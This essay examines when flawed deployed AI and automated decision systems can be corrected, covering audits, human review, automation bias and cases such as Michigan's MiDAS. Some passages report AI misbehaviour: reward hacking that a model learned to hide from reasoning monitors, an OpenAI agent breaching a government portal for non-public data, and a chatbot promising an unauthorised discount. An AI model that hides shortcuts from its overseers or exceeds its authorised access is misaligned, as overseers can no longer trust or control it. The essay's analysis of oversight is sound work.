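# When flawed AI systems in wide use can still be corrected, and when they cannot

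## What it takes to correct a flawed system in use

Governments, companies and police forces now use software to make many decisions about people, or to guide the staff who make them. These programs rank job applicants, pick out benefit claims for a fraud check, match a face in camera footage to a name, set how many hours of home care a disabled person receives, and answer customers on a company's behalf. Some use machine learning, meaning that developers fit the program to past examples, while others apply handwritten rules. A deployed system is a program that an organisation has put to real use, so that its outputs affect people or property.

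All deployed AI systems make mistakes, as did the people who used to do the same work without them. Correction means fixing mistakes after the system is in use, from reversing one refusal to switching the system off. This is harder than testing before release because the organisation has already arranged its work around the system and the errors are already affecting the public.

### One fault, many cases

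A faulty rule gives the same wrong answer to everyone it applies to, at every desk, until somebody changes it. When a clerk misreads a form, by contrast, the mistake harms the person who sent it in, and the clerk at the next desk would probably have read it correctly.

A 2026 case in New Zealand did not depend on AI. A new law required the Ministry of Social Development to check at least once every 52 weeks whether people on certain payments still qualified, and the bill's explanatory note foresaw automated decision-making for parts of those reviews. NEWS WIRE's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026) reported that the list of payments exempt from suspension did not include the Winter Energy Payment. A review of another entitlement could therefore stop it. The Public Service Association's *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026), a trade union's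 statement on the ministry's internal review, reports that 6,270 pensioners missed out and that 14,450 people wrongly lost benefits because staff had fallen behind with paperwork. The union blames job cuts, which it has an interest in opposing. Errors on this scale can happen with or without software, and what matters is that a single cause affects thousands of people.

The same thing can happen across institutions that share a product. Computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the theory that a shared scoring rule may look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy but independent evaluators would, because the failures coincide. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly describes losing the benefit of having several decision-makers. If one employer's software wrongly marks down a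 job applicant, the applicant can normally try another employer, but that may not help if all the employers use the same software.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm excludes more people than separate ones do. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates in turn. With a single shared ranking, there are six possible orders, and any given candidate comes last, and so gets no job, in two of them. With two separate rankings, there are 36 possible pairs, and the same candidate gets no job in 12. The chance is one in three either way, since there are only two jobs. The argument seems right for jobs but carries over poorly to benefits or arrests, where the number of places isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, separate algorithms would give people more chances. They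 also point out that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes come from one algorithm than from many, which applies to benefits and arrests too. A fault in a shared algorithm can do a great deal of harm before anyone repairs it, but a single repair then fixes it for everyone.

### Doing the task badly, and doing the wrong task

A competence failure occurs when a system does its task badly. The plainest examples come from facial recognition. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes how police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 after a match wrongly tied him to a cheque fraud in Kentucky. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he was not at the bank. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked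 to the technology in recent years. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* covers one of the longest detentions, that of a Tennessee woman who is now suing for $10 million. In these cases, nobody disputes that the software should have identified the right person.

A goal failure occurs when a system does its task well but the task is not what people want done. It often starts with a proxy goal, a measurable target that stands in for what people care about. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary delivery company that pays its drivers a bonus for delivering every parcel, and counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans its barcode at the address. A driver can scan every parcel and keep them all, even though the scanner works perfectly. The paper also cites the bank Wells Fargo as an example, which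 critics accused of rewarding staff so heavily for each additional account a customer opened that staff set up fake ones.

Chin and colleagues give two AI cases. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and the software involved was "presumably" optimised to flag applicants by certain nationality and income characteristics. Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that company policy did not allow, presumably because its training favoured seeming helpful. Chin and colleagues are right to hedge, because both cases could also be explained by incompetence, since the fraud detector picked out honest people and the chatbot got the policy wrong. A rough test for incompetence is whether a more accurate version of the same system would resolve the complaint. A better face matcher would send fewer innocent people to jail,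 but a better barcode scanner would not help the customers without parcels. The Dutch software treated foreign and dual nationality as risk factors, and applying that rule more precisely would not have made it acceptable.

The common hope that people can always beat a flawed system because of its flaws has some basis when the failure is one of competence. Such a system may blunder in public, or somebody may learn to fool it. Osorio had an alibi, and a person may be able to slip past software that confuses faces. But a goal failure doesn't make a system less capable. A system that pursues the wrong target skilfully may be just as good at detecting evasion, and its own performance figures will show success. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described how a whole society might go wrong in this way.

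Even competence failures can be harder to correct than hoped. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that organisations rarely adopt an obviously broken system at scale. Systems in wide use have mostly been right often enough to earn routine trust, so their remaining errors tend to be plausible ones. The paper is a perspective piece and gives no figures for how often this holds, but the selection effect is easy to believe.

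### The control loop

To say what correction requires, it helps to know what being in control requires. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable, and not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. Whoever sets the goal needs some system for reaching it, and that system has to run a loop of three steps:

1. Sensing: it takes in information about the part of the world that matters to the goal.
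2. Decision-making: it works out from that information what to do.
3. Intervention: it acts, and the next round of sensing picks up what the action changed.

A thermostat corrects the temperature with a thermometer, a setting and a heater. An institution relies on people, forms, meetings and software to make corrections, and any of the steps can fail. A bus company that plans its routes using data from its timetable app will miss the elderly passengers who never use the app. Before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster in 1986, engineers had correctly identified the danger of a seal failing in the cold, but NASA's managers decided to launch anyway. A doctor may choose the right antibiotic but get it too late.

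A control loop can have all its parts in order and still be too weak. It also needs what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning that the controller must have enough different responses for the disturbances it meets. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may not cope with a blizzard, and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless however powerful the heater is. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will do in practice, its effective variety. If the owner has set the heater never to run at full power, the unused power doesn't help in a blizzard. Similarly, a reviewer may have the formal right to reject a computer's recommendation but never do so.

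The number of cases alone can exceed a controller's capacity to respond. An office that handles one complaint well may fail when a thousand arrive at once. The New Zealand backlog looks like an example. Staff presumably knew how to carry out a single review, but there were too many to do. According to the passage of the internal review that the Public Service Association quotes, the ministry's automatic emails warning people of suspension also brought in more enquiries at the worst moment.

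A deployed system runs a loop of decisions about claimants, applicants or suspects. To correct it, someone must run a second loop around the first, in which they detect the system's errors, decide what to do about them and act on the system. The routes to correction involve different parts of this outer loop.

| Route | What people do | Place in the outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Find out that outputs are wrong | Sensing |
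| Override | Replace one output with another decision, from inside the process | The whole loop, for a single case |
| Contestation | Make an open demand on those responsible for a decision or a system | Carries outsiders' knowledge in, and presses for a decision |
| Resistance | Evade, mislead or refuse to cooperate with the system, asking its owner for nothing | Bypasses the loop; for the owner it is one more disturbance |
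| Withdrawal | Take the whole system out of use | Intervention on the system itself |

Human oversight means that people inside an organisation watch a system in use and have the power to change or stop what it does. Contestation and resistance come from outside the organisation, and are easily confused. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 43 real disputes over AI systems, distinguishes them by whether someone makes a demand. A woman who covers her face in front of a police camera is resisting. If she sues the police force or petitions the city council to take the camera down, she is contesting, because she has called on somebody identifiable to explain, compensate or change course. Resistance may protect her well, but it gives the camera's owner no reason to answer her and may not alert them that anything is wrong.

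### What exactly gets corrected

People may want to correct a single decision, a system, an institution's practice, or a society's direction. Correcting one of these does not necessarily correct the next.

Osorio no longer faces charges, so the decision in his case has been corrected, but the practice is still in dispute. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective go ahead, holding that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech reports that, according to the complaint, the police department's policy already treated matches as investigative leads and not as proof of identity. If that is so, a better written rule would not have kept him out of jail, and detectives need to change what they do when a match comes up.

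Pi and colleagues repeatedly found the same gaps between levels. Arkansas used an algorithm to set home-care hours under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and nearly half of the recipients had substantial cuts. The state gave back pay to people who had challenged the algorithm but resisted both an audit and withdrawal, and abandoned it only after lawsuits and a public outcry. In Idaho, a dispute over a formula for Medicaid budgets led to a 2017 settlement that required the state to replace the formula, which it had still not finished doing in 2026. Even after one body withdraws a system, the system can reappear elsewhere.

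People do not always have to win individual remedies before a system changes. The chatbot company Character.AI restricted minors' access to its chats before any of the individual lawsuits against it had ended. Sometimes individual remedies and changes to the system come together. When British students protested in 2020 against an algorithm that had set their A-level grades, the government corrected the grades and dropped the algorithm within the year. The harm was immediate, everyone knew who was responsible, and a cheap alternative was available. Pi and colleagues worked from press reports, court papers and other public records, so little can be inferred from their cases about how common any of these outcomes is. Their sources would miss faults that an organisation quietly repaired and complaints that went unanswered.

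The direction of a society is the hardest of the four to define. It concerns which goals people pursue through AI systems and how much they hand over to them. The closest example among the 43 disputes is from Germany, where five years of pressure from civil society groups ended with the Federal Constitutional Court striking down the provisions behind a police data-analysis system in the state of Hesse. The ruling changed the legal basis for more than one program, but no court could settle how much policing Germans want to leave to software. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity as a whole has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. An aggrieved claimant can write to a ministry, but no comparable body takes complaints about where society is heading.

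A failure at a low level does not always cause one at a higher level, though. A delivery company that loses one lorry sends another, and its customers may never know. But if an earthquake stops most of the fleet, the company can no longer deliver. So when a low-level correction fails, it helps to check how many others are failing with it and whether anything at a higher level still works.

### An institution's capacity to correct errors

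All these routes depend on what Kasneci and Kasneci call an institution's error-correcting capacity, which is the extent to which errors remain visible, contestable, containable and recoverable. They single out failures that "degrade correction" by weakening the people and procedures that would otherwise have caught them. A wrong fraud flag is an ordinary error, but it is worse if a fraud system leads a ministry to dismiss the staff who could recognise a wrong flag, even if the system is wrong less often than they were.

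*Who Can Change Course?* (2026) sets more exact requirements: a way to record the evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned reply that others can review, and the practical power to carry out that reply. An advisory panel does not meet this standard if its findings never reach the people who control the contract. An institution that investigates a complaint and keeps its system may meet the standard if it documents its reasons and safeguards and can still revise the decision. The number of systems withdrawn is therefore a poor measure of the capacity to correct them.

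*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses a four-grade scale for whether a system can be corrected. The top grade, "strong", requires an outside authority with a statutory power to correct or halt the system, and evidence that it has used that power. The grade is "strained" if correction rests mainly on voluntary compliance or internal procedures, and "failing" if there is no outside mechanism. The paper separately grades whether affected people can contest the system, which is sensible because a regulator may be able to stop a system that those people have no means of challenging.

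Some people expect institutions to notice errors and adapt. Errors lose institutions money, votes and reputation, so somebody eventually fixes them, as the British government did with the A-level grades. Others expect people to keep fixing one fault after another while the skills, staff and bargaining power they need to do so decline, until correction is no longer possible. Researchers discuss this worry as gradual disempowerment, and others respond by pointing to society's resilience. Both views would predict a good record of repairs up to now, so such a record is little help in choosing between them.

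## Finding out that a system is going wrong

Before anyone can overrule a decision, challenge it or have a system withdrawn, somebody has to see a wrong output, recognise it as wrong and connect it to the system. The most harmful faults are not always the easiest to see, and a record of past repairs leaves out the faults that nobody found.

### Visible and silent errors

An error can be noticed when it reaches someone who knows the right answer. Osorio knew he had not been at the bank where the face match placed him, and he could show it. He also had a strong reason to pursue the error because he had been in jail.

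An error is silent when nobody it affects is both able and willing to report it. Most fraud detectors wrongly flag some honest claimants and miss some dishonest ones. An honest claimant will probably object once she finds out she was flagged, but a dishonest one who was passed has every reason to keep quiet. An agency that relies on complaints will therefore hear only about the false accusations and won't know how much fraud it misses. Errors can also be silent because some of the people they harm can't recognize them as errors. A disabled man whose home-care hours fall may be sure that he needs more but unable to tell whether a formula went wrong or the state became less generous.

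Errors can also go unnoticed because the harm is spread thinly. Suppose a program underpays 100,000 pensioners by $2 a week. Together they lose $10.4 million a year, but each loses only $104, and few will recalculate their pension to find the error. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) helps to explain why. In its model, checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above κ/(c − R), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, c is the time lost if it is missed and R is the time needed to fix it, all in minutes. If an error takes five minutes to find and ten to fix, and missing it wastes ten hours, the threshold is about 0.85%. Lijo had in mind workers who review AI drafts, but the model also applies to a person reading a letter from a benefits office. If the money that person loses through a missed error is worth only 20 minutes of their time, the threshold rises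 to 50%, so checking makes sense only if more than half the letters are wrong. An auditor or regulator can reach a different answer by counting everyone's losses together.

### Missing outcomes

Sometimes a system's decision prevents anyone from getting the evidence needed to tell whether it was right. If an employer's software turns down an applicant, nobody learns how well she would have done the job. The employer therefore finds out about its bad hires but not about the good applicants it rejected.

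If a lender's software accepts 4,000 of 10,000 applicants and 200 of those borrowers later default, the lender's records will show that 95% of its loans were repaid. The records would be the same whether 300 or 3,000 of the 6,000 people it refused would have repaid. Retraining the software on those records doesn't correct mistaken refusals, because they contain no repayments by people the lender refused.

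The most direct remedy is to accept a small random share of those the system would reject. If the lender approves 120 of the 6,000 and 60 repay, then about half of the people it refuses would probably have repaid, give or take nine percentage points. This test costs the lender 60 bad loans. A court could hardly release a random sample of the prisoners its software rates as dangerous, so in some settings people have to rely on weaker evidence. An employer might, for example, look at how its rejected applicants performed at other firms. But if those firms all use the same software, few of the applicants will have been hired anywhere, and the employer will have little evidence to examine.

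### How many cases an audit needs

An organisation can look for errors without waiting for complaints by picking past decisions at random and having someone work out the right answer in each. The more cases this audit covers, the more reassuring it is to find no errors.

Call the true error rate p. The chance that n independent cases all turn out to be correct is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit, set this chance to 5%:

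(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases checked, all correct | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Wrong decisions this allows per million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
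| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Ruling out a 1% error rate takes about 300 cases with no errors. In Lijo's example, checking drafts stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below 0.85%, and a worker has to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be confident that it has. If an auditor finds one error in 300 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.6%, and ruling out 1% then takes a total sample of about 470 with no further errors.

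The 95% confidence level means that if the true error rate is exactly 1%, about one audit in 20 will still come out clean. A company that repeats the audit until it gets a clean result, and publishes only that one, has therefore shown very little. A clean result for the whole caseload may also hide a problem in a small group. If 5% of the people in a sample of 300 have a foreign surname, the audit has checked only 15 such people, and an error rate of 18% in that group is still plausible.

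The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent. Auditors often save effort by choosing a few offices and checking many files in each, but files from the same office may share a fault. If a fault affects either every case in an office or none, checking 30 files from one office reveals no more than checking one. An audit that finds no errors in 30 files from each of ten offices then has 300 clean cases that count as only ten, and more than a quarter of all decisions could still be wrong. Most faults are less extreme, and survey statisticians allow for them by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per office and ρ measures how alike those cases are. With m = 30 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 300 cases count as about 77, and the rule of three gives a limit of about 4%. Drawing a few files from each of many offices avoids most of this loss. An audit of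 last year's decisions also doesn't cover a fault that a software update introduced last week.

No such formula can correct the result if the cases were not chosen at random. Managers may hand over their tidiest files, or auditors may look only at cases that have drawn complaints. Neither sample represents the whole caseload, and adding more files chosen the same way doesn't change that.

Finally, the auditor must be able to recognise errors. An auditor who spots only half of them needs about 600 clean cases instead of 300. If he applies the same mistaken rule as the system, he will find no errors, however many cases he checks.

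### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 until August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency relied on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and set penalties, in many cases without any staff involvement. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases, and that a state review of some of them found the system wrong 93% of the time.

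The 93% figure applies only to fraud findings that the computer made alone, and it is too high for the system as a whole. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state had reviewed 22,427 of these cases and found that 20,965 were not fraud. Another 28,000 or so cases had involved staff to some degree. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reviewed 14,454 of them by May 2017 and reversed 47.5%. If that rate held for the rest, about two thirds of all the findings were wrong. The completed review had a similar result, reversing about 44,000 of more than 62,000 cases, according to WKAR (2017), a local public broadcaster.

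The agency also listed why it had reversed cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. A worker might earn $1,300 a week for five weeks, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter, which averages $500 a week, so she appears to have been earning in weeks when she told the state she had no wages. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this kind of averaging, which Australia's Robodebt scheme also used. The agency now reverses such a finding unless the employer supplies a weekly breakdown, which the agency often struggles to get. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have been working while they claimed benefits, but the state had no adequate evidence that they were.

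Each accused person saw only their own case, and often very little of it. Northern Express describes Martin, a claimant whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. MiDAS treated the mismatch as fraud. Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name, and learned the details of the accusation only at the end. Until then, she could not have known that other claimants might have been accused for the same reason.

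Many other people never contested the findings against them. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state's Auditor General found many people had received no notification, and the law gave them only 30 days to object. Only 8% of appealed findings survived, which was a strong warning. The completed review covered people who had not appealed, and it showed that the low survival rate was not just because guilty people rarely appeal.

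Meanwhile, the agency's own figures looked good. *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (Michigan Public, 2015) reports that in August 2015 officials were still crediting MiDAS with saving money and rooting out fraud. The fund that received the penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. This growth could not show whether the system was working, because accusing thousands of innocent people would also have brought in more money.

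A very small audit would have shown that the system was failing. Because 93% of the fully automated findings were wrong, three drawn at random would all have been correct only about once in 3,000 attempts. An official could have discovered the problem in an afternoon by taking a handful of files and asking claimants and employers for the weekly figures. Running the quarterly average again would not have revealed it. The agency stopped automatic findings 22 months after they began, but compensation took much longer. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, which a court approved in January 2024.

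### Removing the warning and leaving the fault

In MiDAS, the warnings were visible to anyone who looked. An organisation can also destroy a warning sign by trying to improve it, and a recent example from large language models has been unusually well measured.

Many of these models reason in writing before they answer. People can search this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini and found that this could be far more effective than monitoring o3-mini's actions and outputs alone.

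Penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut can make its shortcuts harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

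The underlying behaviour seems to have become slightly worse. According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions during the run. If that means 26% more shortcuts, the number of shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. The run was small and not part of any production model. Still, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

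Taking a shortcut and writing about it are separate behaviours. A model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut and losing the extra score, or it can keep both by not mentioning the shortcut. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, which helps explain why some of the change was in the wording. Institutions can make the same mistake. A benefits agency that halves the time allowed for appeals will probably receive fewer of them, but its decisions will be no better. To find out whether a fault has gone, people need a measure that the pressure did not affect, such as a random audit or tests not used in training. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

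Restraint may not be enough to keep models' written reasoning useful as evidence. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that he and his colleagues at Anthropic worry that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

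Anthropic's team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Some of the tools translate these numbers into readable text. According to Lindsey, the tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already uses in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Such monitors might catch a shortcut that the model never mentions. Developers would presumably have to avoid training models against these monitors too, or risk repeating Google's accident with the activations. The monitors also need access to the inside of the model, so a council that rents a chatbot would have to rely on the supplier to run them and report the findings.

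### When the developer knows first

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that takes many steps on its own to finish a task) broke into an Australian government website. The government learned of it from OpenAI nearly three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that Services Australia runs. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective search through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia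 at an address meant for tips from the public, where staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security authorities nine days after the email.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

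Until the first of these points, even the company whose agent had caused the fault had not noticed it. Random sampling would have helped little. By the rule of three, ruling out an event that happens once in a million runs takes about three million checks that find nothing, so a developer looking for rare and serious incidents has to search everything or search where trouble is most likely. OpenAI's search worked, but the company ran it after the incident.

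For about the next four weeks, OpenAI knew about the problem but Services Australia, whose website was vulnerable, did not. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that even after the email, officials were not confident they understood what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing later in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" and objected to the way it had notified the government. An inquiry will examine, among other things, why Australia's security agencies did not detect the breach themselves.

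The harm in this case was small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and the government found no access to personal information. Officials closed the site and moved the data to more secure systems, which they could do only because OpenAI had told them about the weakness. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better. It had already announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation. Days after the apology, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported that the company had disclosed a further breach.

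## Checking whether the human reviewer can overrule it

Many organisations have staff review a system's outputs before they take effect. This keeps a mistake from reaching the public when the reviewer spots the wrong output and overrides it. A reviewer who approves everything leaves the decisions unchanged, but the organisation can now claim that a person made them.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress that human oversight has to be deliberate. An organisation has to choose the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Overseers need enough understanding to see when something is wrong and enough control to change it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight leaves people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

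The framework has at least three layers, and a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans might have all of them. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient, a developer watches results across many patients and retrains the system if the results get worse, and a compliance officer can order that retraining. Only the radiologist's correction is an override. A hospital that relied on overrides alone would have to catch the same error again in every patient it affected.

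### What a reviewer needs

The conditions for a real override are fairly easy to list, and an outsider can check for most of them.

| What the reviewer needs | How to check |
|---|---|
| Independent information | List what the reviewer can consult that the system neither produced nor used |
| Competence | Ask the reviewer to explain a recent decision without the system's help |
| Time | Divide the reviewer's hours by the number of cases |
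| Authority | Look for overrides that took effect although a manager disagreed |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Compare how managers treat a wrong override and a wrong approval |

Without independent information, a reviewer can only repeat the system's work, like an official in Michigan recalculating a claimant's quarterly average. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) rejects the assumption that a decision isn't automated as long as a person makes the final choice. By the time the person sees a recommendation, the software has already selected the relevant data and drawn conclusions from them. If the person accepts the recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is effectively automated, which some researchers call "quasi-automation".

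The EDPS's example is a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to grade suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement doesn't prove that they deferred to it, since people should usually agree with a tool that is usually right. Either way, the EDPS sensibly advises organisations to treat a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

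Reviewers' competence is becoming a problem even at the companies that build AI. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If nobody can, the work would stop until somebody understands it. They know of no leading developer that has published such a rule. A benefits office could copy the idea with little effort by asking caseworkers to explain decisions they approved last week. It might need to repeat the exercise, because people who rely on a system can lose the skill to check it.

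The simplest condition to test is whether the reviewer has enough time. Reviewing 10,000 decisions a year at five minutes each takes 833 hours, or about half of one person's working year. If the office sets aside an hour a week, the reviewer has less than 19 seconds per decision.

A review arrangement that looks thorough can also lack authority. In 2020, Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to set A-level grades, and students protested against the results. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

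Even reviewers with full authority to override a system may not use it. The EDPS points out that they may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later turns out to be correct. Reviewers can blame the software if they approve a wrong output, but they have nobody else to blame if they wrongly override it. They should still have some accountability. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. It matters whether managers hold reviewers to account for being wrong or for disagreeing with the software.

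### The evidence on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Much of the thinking about it goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Designers automate the tasks they can, including work that people do well, and leave people with the rest, such as watching for the machine's rare failures. People do this monitoring badly. Bainbridge pointed out that even a motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

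People are more likely to miss something they are looking for simply because it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for particular objects in images of cluttered bags. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. If the same holds for people reviewing AI outputs, making a system more accurate also makes its remaining errors harder to catch.

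Experience helps reviewers overrule a wrong AI suggestion, but not enough. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%.

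People who use AI for office work can make the same mistake. Lijo reports an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI reached the correct answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60.0% for those who also received an overview of how to prompt it. Both groups with GPT-4 finished faster. Current models would probably get this task right, but people now have to judge plausible wrong answers to harder questions. Lijo cautions that the consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have seen little reason to check carefully in an experiment where a wrong answer had no consequences.

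*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), an earlier study of real work, suggests the opposite. At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and software gives them a risk score for each report. A technical fault made some scores wrong. Screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when departing from a score required a supervisor's approval.

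One likely reason is that the screeners had information the software lacked. They could use the caller's account as well as the county's records, while the radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly rated. The screeners were also doing their ordinary jobs, with a child's safety at stake. The Allegheny result is good evidence that automation bias isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that reviewers without those advantages would do as well.

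### How review can add errors

A reviewer can also overrule a correct decision. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 200 of them, or 2%, are wrong. The reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 5% of the correct decisions.

| | Wrong before review | Correct before review |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 200 | 9,800 |
| Reviewer changes | 120 | 490 |
| Reviewer leaves alone | 80 | 9,310 |

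The reviewer corrects 120 of the AI system's 200 wrong decisions but also makes 490 of its 9,800 correct ones wrong. The review therefore raises the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 570, even though the reviewer catches most errors and leaves 95% of the correct decisions alone. This happens because the system makes 49 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones.

Let p be the system's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if

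p × c > (1 − p) × f

In the example, the left side is 0.012 and the right side is 0.049. The reviewer would break even by wrongly changing only about 1.2% of the correct decisions. Without any improvement, the same reviewer would start to help if the system were wrong more than 7.7% of the time. In Michigan, where 93% of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, even this mediocre reviewer would have fixed 5,580 of every 10,000 findings and spoiled 35.

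The review in the example would still be worthwhile if each mistake it fixed was more than about four times as harmful as each one it introduced. An agency can make this more likely by allowing reviewers to change decisions only in the claimant's favour, because a mistaken override would then cost the agency money but leave nobody without an income.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve on that result when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen it when the AI was better. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) lists the belief that mixed systems work better as a false assumption.

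An override rate proves little, because very different reviewers could have the same rate. In the example, the reviewer changes 610 of 10,000 decisions, a rate of 6.1%, which an organisation might present as evidence of independent judgement.

| Reviewer with 610 overrides | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks decisions at random | 12 | 598 | 786 |
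| Catches 60% of errors | 120 | 490 | 570 |
| Catches every error | 200 | 410 | 410 |

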